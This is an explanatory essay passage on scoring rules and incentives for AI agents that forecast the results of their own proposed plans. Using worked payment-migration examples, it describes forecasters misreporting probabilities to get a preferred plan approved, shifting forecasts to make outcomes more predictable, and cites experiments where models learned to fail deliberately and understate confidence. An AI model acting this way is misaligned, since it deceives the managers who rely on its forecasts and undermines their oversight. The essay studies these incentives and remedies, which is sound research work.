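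A larger obstacle to using asymmetric rules for approval by rollout is that somebody has to define success. This is easy for a quiz question, but a rollout describes outages, lost transactions, costs and annoyed customers, and an asymmetric rule needs a value for each combination. Hudson sees the main attraction of symmetric rules as avoiding this step, since human preferences over all outcomes are notoriously hard to specify. A manager who could fully specify her preferences would have much less need to read rollouts.

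### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

So far, the forecaster's only incentive to influence which plan the manager approves has been its score. An agent that forecasts the outcome of its own proposal may well have another. If training rewards the agent for finished tasks, and a rejected plan finishes nothing, the agent has an incentive to get its plan approved regardless of how accurate its forecast is.

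*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses this conflict using a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. In the payment example, suppose the weekend switch is safe unless the bank settles its accounts late that weekend. The manager will approve the switch if the forecast chance of late settlement is below 30%. The forecaster puts the chance at 40%, and approval is worth 0.05 to it, on the same scale as the Brier score.

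An honest forecast of 40% leads to the gradual migration and an expected score of −0.24. A forecast of 29% lowers the expected score to about −0.25 but gets the weekend switch approved, which adds 0.05 and brings the total to about −0.20. The forecaster therefore does better with the false forecast. This would remain true at any true probability from 30% up to about 52%, above which the loss of accuracy outweighs the 0.05.

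Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the stake. With S for a strictly proper score, d for the decision that follows from the forecast, and b(d) for what that decision is worth to the forecaster, the payment is

S(f, y) − b(d).

The forecaster's total benefit is this payment plus b(d), so the stake cancels out and an ordinary scoring rule remains. In the example, the manager deducts 0.05 whenever she approves the weekend switch. This lowers the forecaster's benefit from reporting 29% from −0.20 to −0.25, below the −0.24 it gets for an honest forecast. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The manager has to remove whatever the forecaster could gain by influencing her decision, but she doesn't have to compensate it for a decision it dislikes.

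She does not have to reveal her 30% threshold in advance either. She can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct the value of whichever decision she makes. Secrecy without the deduction would weaken the forecaster's incentive to mislead her but not remove it, because the forecaster could still roughly guess the threshold.

But the manager has to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster. If she knows this only to within a margin δ, and sets her estimates consistently (for example, always at the midpoint of the possible range), the forecaster can gain at most δ by misreporting. Under the Brier score, the forecast can then be wrong by at most the square root of δ, so a margin of 0.01 allows an error of up to ten percentage points. If she multiplies the Brier score by 100 and changes nothing else, the maximum error shrinks to one point. The forecaster also gains most from misreporting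 when the true probability is close to the manager's threshold, where choosing the wrong plan does her relatively little harm.

A human expert might refuse such terms because the deductions can exceed the payments, and Boutilier calculates how much extra pay would keep the expert willing. Developers usually don't need to pay an AI forecaster this extra amount, but they have more trouble identifying its stake in the decision. They know what reward they set during training, but the tendencies the model learned from it may differ, and no pay records or family ties reveal them.

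Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. Rain and late settlement by the bank fit this assumption, but an outage that depends on the chosen plan does not. Chen and colleagues instead let outcomes depend on the action, but assume that the experts don't care which action the company takes. When an agent forecasts the results of its own proposal, the outcome depends on the chosen plan and the agent cares which plan is chosen.

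### When the stake is private

Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, studies a manager who asks a forecaster for a probability when only the forecaster knows its own stake in the decision. The manager can set any payment for each combination of report and outcome. Cowgill proves that if two different stakes are possible, and a forecaster with either stake could hold any belief, no payment scheme can make honesty optimal for every forecaster and also let the report influence the decision.

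Suppose that reports just below 30% lead to the weekend switch and reports just above lead to the migration. A forecaster whose belief is almost exactly 30% can report either side while losing almost no accuracy. To keep it honest, the payment must be lower on the weekend-switch side by exactly the forecaster's stake, meaning what the weekend switch is worth to it. The difference must be 0.05 for a forecaster with a stake of 0.05 and 0.06 for one with a stake of 0.06, so no single payment schedule can keep both honest.

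Randomising the decision so that its probability changes smoothly with the report doesn't help. Let x(p) be the probability that the manager takes the action after an honest report of p, let θ be the forecaster's stake, and let t(p) be the payment it expects to make. Its expected benefit is

U(p) = θx(p) − t(p).

When honesty is optimal, a small change in belief affects U only by changing the odds of the payments attached to the current report. Those payments are the same for every stake, so the benefit curves for a low stake L and a high stake H have the same slope at every p, and the distance between them is constant. That distance is (H − L)x(p), so x(p) must also be constant, however close together the two stakes are.

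Cowgill's theorem concerns exact honesty, so it doesn't rule out informative forecasts from an interested party. Boutilier's bounds show that when uncertainty about that party's stake is small, its misreports are correspondingly limited.

Cowgill's remedy is to ask forecasters for their personal stake in the decision as well as their belief about the outcome. In the paper's main example, a manufacturer considers expanding a factory. Expansion earns the firm 1 if demand is high and loses it 1 if demand is low. A division manager puts the probability of high demand at p and personally values the expansion at θ, between 0 and 1, perhaps because it would bring a bigger budget. The firm expands if θ + p is at least 1, and the manager pays the firm 1 if it expands and demand is low.

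With this charge, the division manager expects to gain θ − (1 − p) from expansion, which is positive exactly when θ + p exceeds 1. A manager with a stake of 0.3 who thinks high demand is 80% likely gains 0.1 on average and has no reason to misreport. At 60%, the manager would lose 0.1 on average and prefers that the firm not expand. Under other decision rules, the firm may also have to pay for honest reports. Cowgill calls this cost implementation rent, and it is zero here.

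The general model assumes that everyone eventually learns the state of demand, but this contract requires a payment only after an expansion, so nobody has to find out what would have happened without one. This is useful for approval by rollout, because a company could similarly penalise a forecaster only when an approved plan fails.

The stake still affects the decision. A division manager with a stake of 0.9 gets the expansion even when the probability of high demand is only 10%. The firm then expects to lose 0.8 on the expansion and comes out ahead only because it expects to collect 0.9 in charges. When the forecaster is an AI model and the charge is a deduction from its training reward, the company collects nothing and is left with the expected loss. It would rather ignore the stake and expand whenever high demand is likely enough, but the theorem rules out making the decision depend on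 belief alone. The company would benefit greatly from knowing the stake from some other source, as Boutilier assumes.

### If the forecaster does not optimise through the choice

All of these arguments assume a forecaster that gives whichever reports score highest after the approver has reacted. A model trained only to predict past events doesn't obviously fit this assumption, since its outputs during training can't change which plans people approved in the past. Hudson suggests several ways it could come to fit. The model might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever forecasters have the best record. A habit learned from historical data might also generalise badly once the model's forecasts have influence.

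If training does reward forecasts through their effect on the choice, the predicted behaviour appears quickly, at least in small networks. Hudson trained such networks to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker chose an action based on the forecasts, and training accounted for how each forecast changed that choice. The networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Errors reinforced themselves because the worse the forecast for an action, the more the network gained by keeping that action from being chosen, and the less pressure there was to correct the forecast. Hudson built the disputed assumption into the experiment, so it shows what follows from the assumption but not how often the assumption holds.

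Experiments with language models provide evidence for one part of the argument, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to fail predictably when this is rewarded. Tan and colleagues trained models to answer questions and state their confidence, under rewards that made it advantageous to fail and confidently predict the failure. On some realistic question sets, the models learned to answer selected questions wrongly and report low confidence. This did not happen under rewards designed to prevent it. Damani and colleagues found that a well-designed reward only slightly reduced accuracy on questions that required combining several documents, from 63.0% with ordinary training to 62.1%, while the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. In both studies the model chose its own answer and no one had to approve it, so neither shows a model misreporting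 one option to get another approved.

Without any such optimisation, the forecaster would not deliberately distort its forecasts, but the forecast for the rejected plan would still go untested. A forecaster with too little data on gradual migrations might honestly put their chance of success at 20% when it is 50%. The manager would then approve the weekend switch, as in the middle row of the table, and her records would not reveal the error.

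Choosing the plan with the best forecast also favours plans whose forecasts are too high. Suppose two plans each have a 50% chance of success, and each forecast is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low, independently of the other. The higher forecast will be 60% three times out of four, and 55% on average. With ten such plans to choose from, the manager will almost always approve one forecast at 60%. Her plans will then fail more often than she expects, even though every forecaster is unbiased.

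Agents are often biased when they assess their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of completing a task before, during and after the attempt. The estimates were too high at every stage, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the attempt tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than those made after reviewing the finished work. The most accurate probabilities came from agents told to look for bugs in the work. A manager who compares an agent's forecast for its own plan with a realistic forecast for the alternative could therefore choose the wrong plan, even if the agent had never been rewarded based on her decision.

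## When the forecast changes the outcome it describes

Suppose the manager has approved the weekend switch and the plan can no longer change. The forecaster can't avoid a penalty by giving a false figure for a plan that gets rejected, because no rejected plan remains and the company will find out whether an outage happens. But the operations team, the bank and the customers also read the forecast, and their reactions affect the risk of an outage.

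Oesterheld and colleagues represent all these reactions with a single function, f (no longer the forecast, as it was in the Brier formula). If the forecaster reports probability p, then f(p) is the true probability of the event after people have read the forecast and responded. If the forecast has no influence, as with rain, f(p) is the same for every p. The function slopes downwards if a warning leads engineers to prevent outages, and upwards if a warning helps cause one.

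A report p is a fixed point if it equals f(p), the true probability of the outcome after p is reported. Such a report is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on them. A report is performatively optimal if it earns the highest expected score when its effect on the outcome is included. It maximises S(p, f(p)), where S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q. A scoring rule therefore rewards honesty only if the performatively optimal report is also a fixed point.

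### When a correct forecast exists

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions contain no sudden jumps. The proof is simple for a yes-or-no event, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it with a graph drawn in a square. The horizontal axis shows the reported probability p, and the vertical axis shows f(p), the true probability once p has been reported. The forecast is correct where the two are equal, which is where the graph of f meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Because f has no jumps, its graph can be drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil, and any such line must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to any number of outcomes.

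There may be more than one fixed point. Banach's theorem guarantees that there is only one if the world dampens the forecast's influence, meaning that for some number L below 1 and any two reports p and p′,

|f(p) − f(p′)| ≤ L |p − p′|.

If L is 0.2, raising the forecast by ten points changes the true risk by at most two.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails. A newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

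f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper could print 10% or 90% and be right either way. The middle point works like a tipping point: a report of 50% produces a true risk of about 48%, and a report of 70% produces one of about 72%. The Brier score rewards an honest 10% and an honest 90% equally, so it doesn't favour the calm outcome over the disastrous one.

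There may be no fixed point if the outcome's probability jumps suddenly as the forecast changes. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid wave exceeds one half. The order prevents the wave, and without the order the wave comes, so every forecast is wrong. A milder version could easily arise at the payment company if the manager calls in extra engineers whenever the forecast risk of an outage is above 15%. The true risk is 8% with them and 20% without them. A forecast of 20% is too high because it brings in the engineers, and a forecast of 8% is too low because it doesn't. The forecaster still scores best by reporting a figure just above 15%. Reporting 16% earns an expected Brier score of −0.08, and no report of 15% or less can do better than about −0.16.

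The forecaster could avoid this trap by reporting both figures, 20% without the engineers and 8% with them. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if nothing more is known about how people react, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the conditions it lists. Besides naming the plan, the rollout would therefore have to state how many engineers are on duty, what customers have heard, how the bank will respond, and anything else the forecast might change. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomised forecasts can be well calibrated even when reactions change abruptly with the forecast, although they may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

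### Why the best-scoring report is usually wrong

Oesterheld and colleagues show that even when reactions to a forecast are smooth and a correct forecast exists, a strictly proper scoring rule almost never gives the correct forecast the highest expected score.

Their proof uses the convex curve that gives the expected score of an honest forecast. Let G(p) be the height of this curve at p, g(p) its slope and g′(p) its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. Gneiting and Raftery showed that the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q is then

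S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), the slope is 2p − 1 and the curvature is 2. To find the best report, replace q with f(p) and differentiate with respect to p. The result is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The first term is the reward for moving the report closer to the truth, and the second is the reward for moving the truth to where scores are higher. At a fixed point the first term is zero, which leaves f′(p)g(p). That product is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the scoring curve is flat there, which for the Brier score means at 50%. Otherwise the forecaster can gain by shifting its report slightly from the fixed point, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the shift, while the gain from influencing the outcome grows in direct proportion to it.

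Oesterheld and colleagues also show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a world with damped reactions and only one fixed point in which some other report still scores better.

The payment company can illustrate the size of the effect. The following figures are invented, and the arithmetic applies the formula above to the Brier score. Suppose the fixed point for an outage is 30%, and that warned customers rush their payments through on Saturday, which lengthens the queue and makes an outage likelier. Each extra ten points in the forecast adds two points to the risk, so the slope of f is 0.2 and

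f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(f(p) − p) + 0.2(2p − 1) = 0, or 0.28 − 1.2p = 0. The best report is therefore 23.3%, which leads to a true risk of 28.7%. If a warning instead makes the staff more careful, the slope might be −0.2. The best report would then be 32.9%, leading to a true risk of 29.4%. The table adds a case in which customers react much more strongly.

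| Effect of a warning | Slope of f | Best-scoring report | True risk after that report | Expected score | Expected score of the honest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an outage likelier | 0.2 | 23.3% | 28.7% | −0.207 | −0.210 |
| Makes staff more careful | −0.2 | 32.9% | 29.4% | −0.209 | −0.210 |
| Makes an outage much likelier | 0.6 | 0% | 12% | −0.120 | −0.210 |

The forecaster understates the risk when a warning would do harm and overstates it when a warning would help. Either way, the outage becomes less likely and the result more predictable. The manager might welcome this, but it works in her favour only because an outage was unlikely to begin with. The Brier score rewards certainty about the outcome, even when the likely outcome is an outage. If the fixed point were 70% and the slope 0.2, the best report would be 76.7%, and the risk would rise to 71.3%.

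In the first two rows, the forecaster gains very little. Individual Brier scores vary by chance far more than that, so it would take more than 10,000 forecasts of each kind for the difference in average scores in the first row to equal the usual random error in such a comparison. Training by plain trial and error might never find the gain. Stronger reactions create a much larger incentive. When f is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the best report under the Brier score is always 0% or 100%. In the third row, the manager reads a 0% risk of an outage when the true risk is 12%.

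Similarly, in the bank-run example, the forecaster gets the best expected score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules by predicting a run, which helps cause it. The best Brier report is 100%, which produces a true risk of 94.6% and an expected score of −0.054, higher than at any of the three fixed points. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a wrong forecast of 100%, so the best report is about 97%, which produces a true risk of about 94%.

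*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same pull towards highly stable worlds in AI systems that predict the future, since those worlds are the easiest to predict accurately. The paper argues that if people refused to act on forecasts of disaster, a fixed point would only have to look good to the people reading it, which would give the system a reason to search for predictable futures that seem good. A forecast that looks bad may still come true if each person gains by acting on it. For example, a depositor who expects a bank run is better off withdrawing early, although everyone would be better off if nobody did.

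### Whether a better scoring rule can limit the error

Rearranging the condition for the best report gives its error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error is the forecast's influence times the slope of the scoring curve, g, divided by its curvature, g′. (A best report of exactly 0% or 100% may not satisfy this equation, but its error can't exceed the same amount.) For the Brier score, g/g′ is p − 0.5, which is at most 0.5 in size. If each one-point change in the forecast moves the risk by at most 0.2 points, the error is at most ten points. For the logarithmic score, the ratio is at most about 0.22, which lowers the limit to about four and a half points. Dividing these limits by 1 − L, where L is the maximum influence (0.2 here), gives the maximum distance between the best report and the fixed point, which is 12.5 points for the Brier score.

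Oesterheld and colleagues simulated two-outcome forecasts with linear reaction functions and found that the largest errors reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the errors shrank, partly because the outcome followed the forecast more closely. The smaller errors offer a manager little reassurance, because a forecaster with that much influence can report almost anything and be accurate.

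The formula suggests reducing the error by choosing a scoring rule whose curvature is large compared with its slope. This is possible for two outcomes. If the slope is g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small. With L = 0.2, a K of 20 keeps the error within one percentage point.

The guarantee requires very uneven stakes. With K = 20, the penalty for misreporting by a given amount is about 28 times as large when the true risk is two thirds as when it is one half, and about nine million times as large at 90% as at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a company couldn't sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and that an AI model trained this way might be much worse at predicting probabilities in the low-stakes range. They also prove that every rule with such a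 guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

Such a rule doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between fixed points either. Under the exponential rule, G rises with p, so in the bank-run example a forecast near 90% scores higher than one near 10%. Someone could reverse this ranking by scoring the probability that no run occurs, but they would first have to know which outcome they wanted.

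Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for three or more outcomes and any given limit on the forecast's influence, no proper scoring rule can make the possible error arbitrarily small. When the influence is small, the error that remains possible under every rule is at least proportional to it.

Geometry helps to explain why. A forecast with three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it, with contour lines like a map's. If the forecaster moves its report slightly along a contour, the penalty depends on how steep the bowl is and how sharply the contour bends. The possible gain from influencing the outcome also depends on the steepness, so a steeper bowl doesn't help and only the bend matters. To keep errors tiny everywhere, every contour would have to bend sharply all the way round, which would make it a small loop. But the contours of a bowl that covers the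 whole triangle can't all be small. With only two outcomes, the forecaster has no contour to move along.

Nearly every rollout has more than two possible outcomes. Even a simple forecast of no outage, a short outage or a long one has three, and the rollouts in the payment example also include faulty records and unfinished transactions. The company can't avoid the problem by asking separate yes-or-no questions and scoring each with its own exponential rule. If one forecaster receives all the scores, their sum is itself a proper scoring rule for the whole forecast, so the impossibility result applies to it.

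Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes under a version of the Brier score to see how large the errors might typically be. In each run they drew a random 5 × 5 matrix, A, and set f(p) = Ap, where p is now the list of five reported probabilities. Each column of A gives the probabilities of the five outcomes if the forecaster declares a particular one certain. Of 1,000 runs, they dropped 52 that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948.

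The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100. For example, a forecast that puts one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven points too low is off by about that much. This inaccuracy was below 0.076 in half of the runs and above 0.138 in a quarter of them. The average distance between the best report and the fixed point was 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even split among the five outcomes, because the scoring curve is steeper there.

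The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results implies that forecasts had an average influence of about 0.56 in these simulated worlds, where influence measures how far a change in the forecast can move the true probabilities. That is nearly three times the slope of 0.2 in the outage example. The simulated worlds were built from random matrices, and nobody has shown that engineers and customers react this strongly to forecasts.

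### Forecasts of quantities

Rollouts also predict quantities, such as how many minutes a system will be down. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) study a forecaster who predicts a number, is penalized by the squared error, and knows that a decision-maker will use the prediction to push the result towards a target. If the forecaster knows exactly how strongly the decision-maker will react, the best forecast is unbiased. In the outage case, by contrast, perfect knowledge of the reaction makes the misreport possible.

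Changing the probability of a yes-or-no event also changes how predictable it is. In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, however, the decision-maker's action shifts the expected number of minutes but not the spread around it, so the forecaster can't make the result more predictable by influencing it.

The incentive to bias the forecast returns when the forecaster is uncertain how people will react. Suppose the system would be down for 70 minutes if nobody reacted, and the manager's target is 10. She cuts the downtime by a share of the gap between the forecast and the target. That share averages half, with a standard deviation of 0.3. An unbiased forecast would be 50 minutes. The best forecast under Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's formula is about 48.5, and the expected downtime is then about 50.8. A higher forecast provokes a larger and less predictable response, so the forecaster does better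 by moving its forecast towards the target.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu developed the model partly because of a puzzle in the inflation forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff, which policymakers use to set interest rates. These forecasts were systematically too high over some long periods and too low over others. Economists have often taken such bias as a sign that forecasters are irrational or mind errors in one direction more than in the other. Feedback could also explain the bias, though Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that it is the only explanation.

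### Adding an auditor

Many experts face audits as well as scores. For example, a court can demand a bank's documents to find out whether the bank misreported a figure. Chan adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and shows that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, audits reduce misreporting but do not eliminate it unless the original probability is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%.

In Chan's drift model, the true probability moves part of the way from its original value, p₀, towards the report. The fraction α says how far, so α = 0.2 reproduces the first case in the outage table. The expected cost of an audit is k/2 times the squared gap between the report and p₀. Under the Brier score, as long as k is large enough for the expected reward to have a single peak and the result lies between 0 and 1, the best report is

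p₀ − α(1 − 2p₀) / (k + 2 − 4α).

With no audits, the best report is 23.3%, as before. With k = 2 it is 27.5%, and with k = 10 it is 29.3%. The best report gets closer to 30% as audits become harsher but never reaches it, because the penalty for a very small misreport is close to zero, while the gain from influencing the outcome is not.

Chan's reversion model describes forecasts that undermine themselves. If a newspaper predicts that a candidate is nearly certain to win, some supporters may stay home, which makes the race closer. The more extreme the report, the more the true probability moves towards 50%. Here the incentives are reversed, so the forecaster overstates probabilities below 50% and understates those above it. A company that doesn't know which way people will react therefore can't simply correct the forecasts it receives.

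The reversion model also raises the question of which forecasts are honest. Chan treats any report other than the original probability as manipulation. If that probability is 80%, reporting 80% lowers the true probability to about 69%. A report of roughly 73% would match the probability that results from it, which makes it honest by Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, but Chan's auditor would penalise it. Chan acknowledges that if every possible report changes the probability, the forecaster can't avoid influencing the outcome.

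Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee whatever happens and keeping the audits. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the outcome, and it minimises the audit penalty by reporting the original probability. This is like employing a salaried expert who is penalised for false reports. As Chan notes, it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, and an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true probability. If an auditor could work out the true risk of an outage, there would be little need for the forecaster.

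### What toy models can show

These models establish that an incentive exists and what its direction is. Oesterheld and colleagues' proofs cover every strictly proper scoring rule and a wide range of smooth reactions, so the problem isn't specific to one formula. But like the arguments about the choice of plan, they assume a forecaster that picks whichever report scores best once people have reacted. Some learning procedures lead to fixed points instead. The models also can't provide the slope of the reaction function, which largely determines whether the error is a fraction of a point or large enough to mislead the manager.

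Experiments show that believing an AI has predicted their choice can change people's behaviour. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a choice between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already settled, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In one study, 41 of 100 people gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with a random process. The AI made no real predictions, and participants chose before learning what it had supposedly predicted.

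In a further experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the supposed prediction after each round. The AI always predicted that some of them would take both boxes and that the rest would take one. Overall, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the prediction for each person never changed. Naito and Shirado call this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

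Ordinary learning could explain much of the rise. When the AI always predicted two boxes, the second box was always empty, so people who took only that one got nothing and had good reason to stop. Behaviour hardly changed in the group where the AI always predicted one box. Also, nobody varied a stated probability and measured the response, which is necessary to estimate the slope of f. Still, anyone who looked only at the record of correct predictions could have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

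## Scoring methods meant to restore honest forecasts

The setup so far has been a single forecaster, a standard scoring rule, and a manager who acts on whichever forecast looks best. Economists and computer scientists have tried changing each of these parts. In their view, a forecaster misreports because its reward makes misreporting worthwhile, so a better reward could make its forecasts trustworthy without anyone inspecting its inner workings. They have proved that their methods work, but the proofs hold only if the approver knows certain things or is willing to take certain risks, and these conditions are usually the weak point when the methods are applied to rollouts.

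### Stating every condition

A forecaster can keep a forecast from affecting its own accuracy by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forecasts global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. If an alarming forecast leads governments to cut pollution, a different scenario occurs, and the forecast for that scenario can still be correct.

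This is guaranteed to work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the conditions it lists. Boeken and colleagues check for this by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and tracing every path from the forecast to the outcome. If any path avoids the listed conditions, they can construct a world that fits the diagram but has no correct forecast, because whatever probability is reported, the report's effect through that path makes the true probability different.

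In the payment example, naming both the approved plan and the number of engineers on duty may still not block every path from the forecast to the outcome. If the operations team reads a reassuring rollout, ten engineers who expect a quiet night may react more slowly than ten who expect trouble. The company would have to list the engineers' attentiveness too, which is hard to measure, or keep the rollout from them.

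The conditions must also share no hidden cause with the outcome. If the manager adds engineers whenever she hears that the bank is having problems, outages will be more common on nights with many engineers. A forecast for "ten engineers on duty" then mixes the effect of the engineers with the effect of the problems that led her to add them.

Long lists of conditions leave most forecasts untested. Two plans, three staffing levels, two possible announcements to customers and two bank schedules make 24 combinations, and the company will observe only one. The forecaster can no longer change whether any single forecast is true, but it can still influence which forecast the company tests.

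Hudson illustrates this with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single figure, the forecaster scores best by reporting exactly 70%, and the patient gets no extra care. If the unit asks for both figures, the forecaster can answer correctly but scores best by reporting 90% without the care and something even higher with it. The unit again withholds the care because it appears to do harm, so the 90% forecast is accurate and the false one is never tested.

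### Removing the reward for predictability

In the intensive care example, the forecast for the chosen option is honest, but Boeken and colleagues prove that this forecast can be dishonest too. Suppose the weekend switch has a 90% chance of success and the gradual migration 50%, but the manager rejects any plan with a forecast above 80% as too good to be true. If the forecaster reports honestly, she approves the migration, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If it reports 80% for the weekend switch, she approves that plan and the expected score rises to −0.10, so the forecaster does better by misreporting the plan that goes ahead.

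They prove that no standard strictly proper scoring rule can prevent this for every way a manager might turn forecasts into decisions. That remains true when the listed conditions block every path, and even when she chooses partly at random, giving each plan some chance of being picked.

Their repair drops the part of the expected Brier score that makes steering worthwhile, −q(1 − q). The forecaster pays only for inaccuracy, (f − q)², which Boeken and colleagues call the divergence between the forecast and the truth. The manager doesn't know q, but she can estimate the divergence if the company carries out the plan several times with the same forecast in force. With n trials, of which a share p̂ end in an outage, the penalty is

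(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The average penalty is exactly (f − q)², where f is the forecast and q is the true risk, even with only two trials. If the risk is 20% and the forecaster reports it honestly, the penalty is 0.04 when neither trial ends in an outage, −0.16 (a reward) when one does and 0.64 when both do. These results have probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%, so the average penalty is zero. An honest forecast of 5% or 50% also has an average penalty of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the manager to a predictable plan.

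The same formula deals with forecasts that change their own outcome. In the earlier case where warned customers make an outage likelier, a report of 23.3% scored better than the honest 30% under the Brier score. Under the divergence penalty, the average penalty is zero for 30% and about 0.003 for 23.3%. But if several forecasts would each prove correct, as in the bank run, they all have a penalty of zero, so the rule doesn't favour the harmless one.

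The method needs repeated trials, but the company will replace its payment system only once, and the formula doesn't work with n = 1. The method suits plans that recur under similar conditions, such as moving customers in batches, provided that the company doesn't change its procedure after the first batch. It also gives the forecaster no reason to be right about plans that nobody carries out, because a false forecast for a rejected plan isn't penalized, although it no longer brings a reward.

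### Carrying out rejected plans at random

The manager can make every forecast count by sometimes carrying out a plan she would rather reject. In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed how to score forecasts in that case. The decision-maker gives every plan some probability, draws one at random and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the plan she drew. If a plan has probability d and its forecast has expected score s, it contributes

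d × (s/d) = s

to the total. The probability cancels out, so the forecaster expects as much as if the company carried out every plan and scored each forecast.

Suppose the gradual migration has a 50% chance of success and the weekend switch 25%, as before, and the manager carries out the plan with the higher forecast nine times in ten. Under ordinary Brier scores, a forecaster that understates the migration's chance as 20% averages about −0.20, which is better than the −0.24 it would average by being honest. If the manager divides each score by the probability that she would carry out that plan, the honest forecast averages −0.44 and the false one −0.53.

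According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the forecaster doesn't need to know how the manager sets the probabilities and only needs to trust that none of them is zero. The manager needs to know them exactly because she divides by them. But Hudson doubts that people usually know how likely they are to choose each option.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment scheme can strictly reward honesty about every plan unless every plan has a chance of going ahead. If two forecasters differ only in their beliefs about a plan that the manager never carries out, any given report has the same expected payment for both, because that plan's outcome never affects what they earn. A forecaster whose honest report pays no more than the other's therefore loses nothing by giving the other's report instead.

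This makes the method unsuitable for dangerous plans. Suppose an agent proposes a third plan that would probably destroy the customer records. To reward an honest warning, the manager must carry out the plan with some probability even after reading it. If she sets that probability at one in a thousand and makes 700 such decisions, she will more likely than not carry out a disastrous plan at least once.

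Lowering a plan's probability of being chosen makes the payments larger. If the probability is one in a million, the manager must multiply the score by a million when the plan is chosen. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, and they give a formula for the lowest probability that a budget allows. If the largest payment before reweighting is $1,000 and the budget is $1 million, each plan needs a probability of at least one in a thousand. An AI forecaster doesn't need to be paid in dollars, but Hudson points out that very small probabilities require a very large amount of training data, because the informative cases almost never occur.

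A promise to act on the draw is also hard to believe. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who must be prepared to hire the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". A forecaster that expects the manager to back out when a terrible plan is drawn has no reason to report honestly about that plan. If the harm would be irreversible, the manager should back out, and she shouldn't make the promise at all. The method makes more sense for choices where a mistake does little harm, such as which ten customers to move first.

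### Paying by results

A manager who doesn't want to gamble can pay the forecaster according to how well the plan turns out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends a plan and predicts its outcome, and a decision-maker who always takes the recommendation. They prove that the expert has an incentive to recommend the best plan only if its reward amounts to holding shares in the project that pay in proportion to the decision-maker's utility, a measure of how good the outcome is for her.

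The manager can also use the shares to learn what the forecaster expects. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the manager sells shares at a price that rises steadily from zero, reaching x when the forecaster holds x shares. A forecaster that recommends the migration expects each share to pay 0.5, so it buys until the price reaches 0.5. It has then paid 0.125 for half a share and expects a profit of 0.125. If it recommends the weekend switch, it stops at a quarter of a share and expects a profit of about 0.03. It therefore prefers the better plan, and the manager can read its estimate from the number of shares it buys. Twice the forecaster's realized profit equals the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success.

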